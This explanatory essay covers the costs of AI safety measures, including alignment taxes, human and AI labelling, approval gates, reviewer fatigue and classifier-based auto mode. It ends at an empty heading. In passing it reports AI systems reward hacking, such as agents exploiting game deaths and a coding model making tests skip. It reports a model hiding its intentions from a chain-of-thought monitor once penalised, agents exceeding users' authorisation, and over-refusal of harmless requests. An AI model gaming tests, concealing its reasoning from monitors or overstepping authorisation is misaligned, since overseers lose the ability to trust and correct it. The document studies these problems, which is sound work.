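# What AI safety measures cost, and which are rejected as too expensive

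## What does an AI safety measure cost, and who pays?

AI safety measures are the steps people take to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some change the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others apply to the finished model, such as tests before release, filters on what users can ask, and people or programs that watch what the model does. Nearly all require wages, computing power or time, or make the model less useful, and developers often narrow, replace or drop a measure for that reason.

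Suppose a company runs AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, for example to run code or send messages. Its agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, and the company wants a person to review each one before it takes effect. At one minute per action and $30 an hour, the reviews take about 16,700 hours and cost $500,000 a day, or more than $180 million a year. The company would need about 2,080 people working eight-hour shifts, even if none of them ever took a day off. Each review costs 50 cents, though many of the actions only open a file. Later sections return to this example.

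### The kinds of cost

Wages are the easiest cost to count, but the company also has to build a review tool, write guidelines and train staff before the first reviewer starts work. These fixed costs are about the same for a thousand actions as for a million, so they matter less as the service grows. The 50 cents per action is a per-use cost, so the total spent on it grows with the service.

The company could replace the reviewers with a monitor, an automated system that examines a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions for signs of harm. Its main expense would then be computing. Running a trained model is called inference, and a monitor that is itself a language model needs inference of its own. The usual measure is overhead, which is the monitor's computing as a percentage of the computing used by the models it monitors. If the agents use ten units of computing and the monitor uses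 one, the overhead is 10%.

Requiring human approval also delays work. An agent that needs forty actions in a row to finish a task, and waits a minute for each to be reviewed, finishes forty minutes late even if the reviewers approve everything. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't make each review faster.

Human attention is also scarcer than you would guess from the wage bill, because the company needs people who can tell a dangerous database command from a routine one and will take the trouble to do so. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, met this problem at the AI company Anthropic when they paid contractors to compare answers from models of different sizes. The ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then barely moved between 13 and 52 billion.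 Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally good, and attributed the result to the contractors' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly.

Safety systems also refuse some harmless requests. Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, runs behind classifiers, which are small automated systems that look for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately set them to fire on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger than at any earlier launch, knowing that it would frustrate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that a request that triggers a classifier goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so a customer with a harmless question gets a weaker answer.

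Four terms describe this kind of trade. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a check catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, whatever check is used. If 100 of the service's million daily actions are harmful, the base rate is 1 in 10,000. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. People often confuse it with recall, which is a share of the harmful cases rather than the flagged ones. Anthropic's safety margin accepts a higher false-alarm rate in exchange for higher recall.

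### The safety tax

Researchers use "safety tax" or "alignment tax" to mean all the extra money, computing power and time a safe system needs, and any performance it loses, compared with an otherwise similar system without the safety measure. In an encyclopedia-style entry for the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, while at the maximum tax the safe version is useless, which leaves a choice between an unsafe system and none. They also credit the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between two responses, persuading companies and governments to pay the tax and doing the technical work that lowers it.

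Jan Leike, then a leader of alignment work at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay in circulation by January 2023. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of making the model safe, in researchers' time, computing, and pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a raw model into one fit to release.

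The earliest measurements were encouraging. Askell and colleagues tested models with and without a long prompt, placed before every request, that contained fourteen fictional conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a language test, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt. But prompts are among the mildest safety measures, and the researchers warned that more intensive ones might well reduce performance.

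About three months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported a more demanding test, in which OpenAI researchers turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own attempts. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to write answers that the second model scored highly. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some reading-comprehension tests and at translating French into English. The researchers removed most of this loss, but not all, by mixing some of GPT-3's original training objective back in.

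The extra training for InstructGPT took under 2% as much computing as training GPT-3 itself. Training the largest model on the contractors' answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is the work of a machine doing a million billion operations a second for a day), and the final version took 60, against 3,640 for GPT-3. Yet Leike later estimated, in what he called a rough guess, that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. If he is close, most of the money went on people, software and experiments that never became the final model. The work added about nine months for the first version, and OpenAI had cut that to three by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect that saving to last, because the same methods stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to judge.

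He also proposed a way to put a price on lost performance, by asking how much extra inference the safer model needs to get back to the old score. If it always has to make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on one task in ten, the tax is 30%: three extra attempts on a tenth of the work. (The essay gives 40%, which counts the first attempt as extra, although the unaligned model needs that one too.)

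*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results for a reasoning model, one that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Before any safety training, the model averaged 63.40% on three tests of mathematics and science and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 harmful questions. The researchers then trained separate copies on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. Training on examples with long reasoning reduced harmful answers to 30.8% and accuracy to 56.31%. Training on short, flat refusals reduced harmful answers to 0.8% and accuracy to 32.49%, which was below the model's accuracy before it learned to reason. The training on refusals took only ten minutes on eight graphics processors, so a measure with almost no development tax can still have a severe performance tax. However, the study used a deliberately simplified training recipe, and its numbers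 are a poor guide to what a large developer loses.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a better method in *SAVeR²*. They train a model on safety and reasoning together, and when the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety update that would damage reasoning. In a model of 7 billion parameters, the average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.50 to 64.82. However, refusals of harmless prompts written to look dangerous rose from 4.67% in the original model to 47.67% after this training. Extra training on harmless prompts brought refusals down to 22.33%, with a slight loss of safety. Ordinary users ask far fewer questions of this kind, so the refusal rate in daily use would be lower, but the reasoning scores alone don't show the increase.

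Averages can also hide losses that differ between tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports an experiment with a common training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Performance was unharmed on one of three tasks, fell a little on another, and deteriorated severely on the third. Drawing on the wider literature, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness side by side and not assuming that a loss is unavoidable, which seems right.

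### Four ways to reject a measure on cost

A company that finds a safety measure too expensive may simply never adopt it, and rarely announces that it has rejected it. This kind of rejection is the hardest to study because it leaves little evidence. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that any technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds that developers count complexity as a cost, as well as lost ability, and recommends safety methods that fit into a company's existing training process.

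A company can also apply a measure to only a sample. Reviewing 1% of the hypothetical service's actions would take about 21 people and $5,000 a day, and nobody would see the other 990,000 actions. Ouyang and colleagues had people supervise their model on only some tasks, because they considered supervising every task prohibitively expensive, and hoped the training would carry over to the rest. For most of the comparisons they collected, they paid for only one contractor's opinion, "for cost reasons", although their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

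Developers can also replace a safety measure with one that uses less computing. The fourteen conversations that Askell and colleagues used ran to 4,600 words, which filled more than half of the text the model could take in at once and used computing on every request. They therefore trained a model to behave as if the conversations were there, a method they called context distillation. Contractors preferred the original about 53% of the time, so the substitute was slightly worse. Anthropic made a worse trade with Fable 5's restrictions on help with building advanced language models. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the company said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them. To release quickly, it chose invisible ones, so users did not know when a safeguard had affected their answers. Anthropic later called this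 choice "the wrong tradeoff".

Finally, a company can put a safety measure in place at launch and postpone the slow work of making it precise, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* tells customers that the model would fall back to an older one on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity, so that they could get the rest of its abilities sooner, and promises fewer false alarms after launch. The company's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes that work as still going on for later models.

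A company may blame cost when it has another reason for rejecting a measure. A useful test is whether it would still object if the measure were free. A hospital that uses the invented service may forbid outsiders to read its patients' records for privacy reasons, whatever its budget. Latency, the delay before a result, rules out a one-minute review for a trading firm that needs each action done within a second, however much the firm spends. Some measures also do not work. When Huang and colleagues gave the long-reasoning safety examples to another model, LIMO32B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 49.49% to 41.41% and its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%, so dropping that measure would be sensible even if it were free.

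### Who pays and who benefits

The developer pays the development tax and the wages. Customers face higher prices, delays, refusals and weaker answers, and they may not find out how large these effects are. *The Batch*, an AI newsletter, pointed out in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that a test score taken without Fable 5's classifiers describes a model the public cannot use, while a score taken with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. The benefit of a safety measure often goes to people who have never used the system and would otherwise have been harmed.

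Competition makes this worse. Leike argues that when several companies sell similar models, customers who care about an ability will move to a seller that has not weakened it, and that being even 10% more expensive might be prohibitive in the long run. His example is OpenAI's DALL·E 2, an image generator that launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he concedes that the products also differed in other ways. A monopolist would feel some of the same pressure, since it would lose sales during any delay.

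Customers will pay for alignment that helps them by making a model follow their instructions, but this doesn't necessarily protect other people. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion, so the performance tax was negative for most uses. But InstructGPT usually did what the user asked even when that could hurt someone, and Leike notes that the preference figures leave out content restrictions.

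A heavy tax can be bearable when the AI system isn't being sold. Leike imagines using AI systems for alignment research, with computing that costs 1% as much as developing the next model. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer could perhaps afford.

By contrast, if one of the invented service's agents deletes the records of someone who is not a customer, that person bears the loss, while the company and its customers would have paid the $500,000 a day that might have prevented it. Whether the company should spend that money depends a good deal on how a cost-benefit analysis counts harm to outsiders. The company can leave that harm out of its own accounts unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

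## Why do people not check everything a model does in training?

Training produces far more behaviour than people could check. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts to score higher next time. Learning a single video game this way can take 100 million steps, and a person checking one step per second nonstop would need more than three years to review them. Developers therefore ask people to judge a small part of the behaviour, and developers look for a cheaper way to judge the rest.

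*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) treats the difficulty of checking everything a model does in training as a safety problem, which it calls scalable oversight. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would be scored on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has that long for every practice attempt. The developer falls back on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper proposes giving the robot its true score on a small share of attempts, so that it learns which quick checks predict that score and when they stop doing so. Several of the main training methods since then follow some version of this plan.

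### A person who can block every move

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn without making a single catastrophic mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't manage this because the agent learns that an action is bad by taking it. They began by having a person watch every frame while an agent played Atari games, slowed down to human speed. The person could block any move before it took effect, in which case the game received a safe move instead and the agent received a penalty.

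The researchers chose events in three Atari games to stand in for catastrophes. In Pong the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. A person oversaw play for about four and a half hours, and the researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate that person's decisions. The Blocker replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of play, which ran at full speed.

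In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents with oversight learned to play well and caused no catastrophes, while agents without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. Agents that were punished heavily for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting how bad they were. Blocking therefore had to continue for as long as the agent was learning, and a person could not do it for that long.

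Oversight worked less well in Road Runner, where an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the second. Researchers call this reward hacking: getting a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of the trick. After 16 million frames the agent found another, in which it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it, in a position that the Blocker apparently did not classify as dangerous. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, and retrained it. This greatly reduced deaths but did not eliminate them, with the average falling from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 with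 no oversight.

To find out whether the method could work elsewhere, Saunders and colleagues wrote down a formula for the human time it needs:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

The total time is C = t_human × ρ × N_cat, where t_human is the time a person takes over one observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, t_human was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N_cat was 120, so C was 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

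The problem is ρ, the inverse of the base rate. Once the Pong agent had learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days around the clock, to teach one very simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year. They concluded that their implementation would not scale.

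The better an agent behaves, the more it costs to collect examples of it behaving badly. In the hypothetical service from the previous section, one action in 10,000 is harmful and each review takes a minute, so finding 120 harmful actions would take 20,000 hours and cost $600,000. In Pong, 120 examples were enough only because the rule was so simple.

Lowering any term in the formula reduces the total. A classifier that learns from fewer examples lowers N_cat, and an agent that seeks out danger early in training lowers ρ. A person could also stop watching while the agent is in familiar situations, but the method for deciding when to call them back must never miss a new danger. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a later robotics system in which a second agent decides when to interrupt a robot in training and how to correct it, while a person remains as a backstop.

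### Comparing instead of watching

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), published a month before the Atari experiments, described a way to use human judgement that took much less human time. The method was meant to teach an agent its goal, and it offered no protection against a first catastrophic mistake. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices, as in OpenAI's later work on InstructGPT. It then scored everything the agent did, including all the behaviour that no person had seen.

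The reward model gives each moment a score and adds up the scores over a clip. If the two totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal totals give a prediction of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices.

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did, which the researchers estimated cut the human feedback needed by roughly a factor of a thousand. About 5,000 comparisons for one Atari game took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Because the labour cost was already close to the computing cost, they saw little to gain from reducing it further.

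The substitute worked well for simulated robots, where training with 700 human comparisons was nearly as effective as training on the true score. One simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Results on Atari games were mixed. The agent trained with human feedback never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing.

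The method also needed people to keep supplying comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent later reached situations that the reward model had not learned to score. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same rally continued indefinitely.

The approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and for a language model it typically takes tens of thousands of human comparisons.

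### Letting a model do the judging

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic used a model instead of paying people to label harm. They wrote a short list of principles in plain English. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using a principle, and rewrote them. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model read pairs of answers and picked the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random from sixteen. This produced 182,831 comparisons. People still supplied the 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness.

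The method saved time as well as wages, because a developer who changes a principle can generate new labels without commissioning them from contractors. The generated labels were arguably better too, since crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. One reason was that earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, so the older model often refused to discuss anything sensitive. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the judges had instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless.

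AI feedback also caused problems. Models trained on it too much became harsh towards users, or told almost anyone who sent a hostile prompt "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues also warned that automating supervision can obscure how decisions are made.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested human and AI labels against each other on equal terms, using three tasks at Google. On the first two, human evaluators compared each trained model with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning. On the third, they judged whether each answer was harmless, and 64% of the baseline's answers were. The researchers also measured how often each reward model agreed with human choices left out of its training data.

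| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to baseline | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to baseline | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's accuracy, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model's accuracy, helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Reward model's accuracy, harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |

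Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label costs $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. The human figure is what Google Cloud's annotation service charged to read 304 words. The AI figure uses GPT-4's list price and covers two queries per comparison. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked again with the order swapped to cancel this out. At those prices, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary data would cost about $62,000 with humans and $5,500 with the model. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the annotators, hiring experts and setting up the model.

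The upper half of the table shows that the poor results for AI labels in the lower half hardly mattered for these tasks. The researchers concluded that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness, and that the real test is to have people judge the finished model. Developers therefore still need some human judgement to find out whether AI labels can replace the rest. Summaries and chat are also easy for an ordinary person to judge, so a good result on them is little evidence of how AI labels would do on work that is harder to judge.

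The price gap has since widened. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a human preference label cost about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes over $10, while a label from a leading model cost less than one cent. The book describes human data as noisy but low in bias. People's mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, but a model biased towards the first answer it is shown will have that bias every time, so buying more of its labels doesn't help. The book advises beginners to start with AI feedback but says large projects will probably bring people back in.

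### Paying people to grade every step

A computer can check the final answer to a mathematics problem at almost no cost, but a model can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and checking only the answer rewards it for doing so. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI therefore spent more on human labelling for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Labellers marked about 800,000 individual steps as good, bad or neutral, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

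The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two training sets differed in size and content, but grading the steps also worked better in a smaller experiment with matched data.

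Even this project had to economise, so labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution and mostly saw wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones. They could not afford to test this with people, so the estimate comes from an experiment in which their largest reward model supplied the labels.

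Other researchers soon automated the step labels too. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual technique. A model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step gets a good mark if many of the completions reach the right answer. Nobody has to label the steps by hand, but the right answer must be known in advance, and a bad step gets a good mark if the model usually recovers from it.

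Small human audits give a rough idea of how often automatic labels are wrong. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), the researchers checked 450 automatic labels and corrected 46, about one in ten. *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers models that search for information before they answer, used another model to write the labels. The researchers graded 50 examples themselves and agreed with that model on 84% of steps. The project's audits also included a leading AI model, and agreement varied greatly by type of step. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.82 for final answers and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The researchers attributed the low figure to the subjectivity of judging whether a passage of reasoning adds anything useful. They noted that such steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but the reason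 for grading steps was to catch wrong reasoning.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a model can also game a trained grader. Its alternative is a program that checks each step against fixed rules, which works where someone can write the rules.

### What human judgement costs now

AI developers still use human labellers. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for them, took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document obtained by the technology site The Information and relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Roughly two thirds of that revenue went to contractors, which implies around $400 million in pay over six months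 from one of several suppliers.

The work has shifted towards highly paid professionals. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports average pay of $111 an hour at Mercor, about fifteen times the minimum wage that Christiano and colleagues used in their calculations. Doctors can earn $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150, while simple tasks across the industry pay $12 to $25. Mercor's chief executive claims that demand is three to four times what the company can supply. Recruiters have since advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a comparison that takes a lawyer five minutes costs $33, more than 3,000 times the price of an AI label.

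These sums can't be read as spending on safety, because much of the work also makes the model more capable and the published figures don't separate the two purposes. Experts write problems that are too hard for a model, then correct its answers. Paying a person also doesn't guarantee that a person makes the judgement. Mercor told Mint that it had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. When that happens, the customer pays an expert's rate for a label that may carry a model's biases.

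### Work that people cannot judge

Hiring more labellers helps only if they can tell good work from bad. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Amodei and colleagues had worried about a user who lacked the time to inspect the office, and this newer definition also covers a user who has the time but can't tell whether the office is clean.

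OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls it "impractical—if not impossible" for a person to review 10,000 or more lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer. OpenAI had been training a reasoning model on coding tasks and using automatic tests to determine its reward. The tests cost almost nothing to run, but the model learned to cheat them, for example by making the software skip every test. Two of its tricks worked in nearly all the training environments.

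OpenAI caught the cheating by having a second model, GPT-4o, read the first model's chain of thought along with its actions. The cheating was often easy to spot because the first model had written out its plan, sometimes in words as plain as "Let's hack". Staff then repaired the two important faults in the environments by hand, without having to read all the code.

OpenAI then tried penalising the model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning, in an experiment where the monitor saw only the chain of thought. The model cheated somewhat less, but it stopped writing down its intentions, and the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. OpenAI recommends that developers avoid strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. A monitor cheap enough to run on everything is therefore most useful when developers keep its results out of the reward, which leaves people to decide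 what to do about each problem it finds.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways for AI systems to help people judge work beyond their own ability, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using any of them in production. It also reports no known research on extending human oversight itself to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

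## Does asking people to approve more actions make AI agents safer?

A bad action by an agent working on real files and accounts can do immediate damage, so developers often put an approval gate in front of the agent. When the agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder, a rule or a classifier decides whether the action can go ahead or must wait for a person to accept or refuse it. The escalation rate is the share of actions that the gate passes to the person. A cautious company might set that rate as high as it can, reasoning that each extra review is another chance to catch a mistake.

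That reasoning assumes that the reviewer examines the three-hundredth request as carefully as the third. In practice, reviewers develop approval fatigue, paying less attention as requests pile up. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which can affect alert reviewers too.

### A model of a tired reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked out how fatigue changes the safest setting for a gate. The model gives a reviewer's chance r of catching a dangerous action, depending on how many requests ℓ the reviewer has handled:

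r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they tire. Up to that point, they catch every dangerous action. Each further request lowers their chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore has an 80% chance at the 35th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

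Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the gate ranks them by how suspicious they look. The table uses Turan's function with a capacity of 25. Its second column is an assumption about how well the gate ranks the actions. The table also assumes that the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the requests.

| Requests to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Dangerous actions caught |
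|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

In this model, asking about all 100 actions is barely better than asking about ten, and much worse than asking about forty. The advantage of asking about forty comes entirely from the ranking. If the gate picked forty actions at random, only four would be dangerous on average and the reviewer would catch 3.8, fewer than by looking at all 100. Even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so cutting requests at random always reduces the total caught.

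Turan applied the function to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 to be blocked. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk and a language model scored the rest. The gate sent every action that scored above a threshold to a reviewer. Turan then varied the threshold and calculated the share of the 83 dangerous actions that would get through, either because the gate didn't send them for review or because the reviewer was too tired to notice them.

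| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger missed at that rate | Danger missed when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewer took part. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data, and says the result follows from that assumption. To test whether people would agree on which actions are risky, Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe, so which actions count as dangerous in this experiment depends partly on Turan's opinion.

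The escalation rates in the table are also a poor guide to how often a real service should ask for approval. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so a gate that asked about well under two thirds of them would have let some dangerous ones through. Agents doing ordinary work mostly take harmless actions, so their safest rate should be far lower.

An attacker can also exploit fatigue by placing a malicious action after many harmless ones. Suppose the gate requires approval for 88% of routine actions, as Turan's did at a cautious setting. Fifty harmless actions then produce 44 requests, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 40% chance of approving the malicious action when it arrives as the 45th. If the gate requires approval for only 26% of routine actions, the same fifty produce 13 requests, too few to tire the reviewer, and the attacker would need about 110 harmless actions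 for a 10% chance of approval. This calculation assumes that the gate sends the malicious action to the reviewer, but a gate that requires approval less often is more likely to let that action through without review.

### What people do at a real gate

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

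Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of actions if 99 in 100 were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people engage with a question when it seems worth answering.

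Many users had also found ways to avoid approval requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Asking for approval too often may therefore lead users to turn off the requests altogether, a risk that Turan's model omits because its reviewer can't opt out.

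Anthropic then had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

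The testers did become less attentive with more requests, as Turan assumed, but they started from a much lower level than Turan's reviewer, who is perfect when fresh. They missed 83% of dangerous commands even before they had time to tire, so asking them to approve fewer actions would have helped only a little.

Anthropic also reported that the testers blocked only six commands that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to review every request.

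The company that published these results was explaining why it had replaced the approval gate, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. Someone guarding their own database would probably do better than 13.6%. But even if real users caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still do worse than the classifier.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic calls the replacement auto mode. It lets some actions through without a check, such as reading a file or editing one inside the user's project, because they are harmless or easy to undo. When Anthropic described the system in March, a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the rest. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

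The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons about them before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and the second reduced this to 0.4%.

The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what its user had authorised. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full cascade missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full cascade's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

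In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

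When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. The system still asks the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, but this happens very rarely.

In March Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every request carefully. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also compared sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

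Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that auto mode might slightly increase computing use, price and delay. In August the company stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the classifier's computing and took on that cost itself. It also reported that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Auto mode probably didn't cause all of that increase, because the most enthusiastic users may have switched first.

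If Anthropic's figures hold up, replacing the person with a classifier made the product both faster and safer, so the safety tax was negative. Such a change is easy for a company to adopt. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers in August, and an update to the announcement dated October 22 extended it to most of Anthropic's other Claude apps. The harder decisions concern actions that a careful person would judge better than the classifier would, because the company would have to pay for that person's review.

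### When the reviewers are professionals

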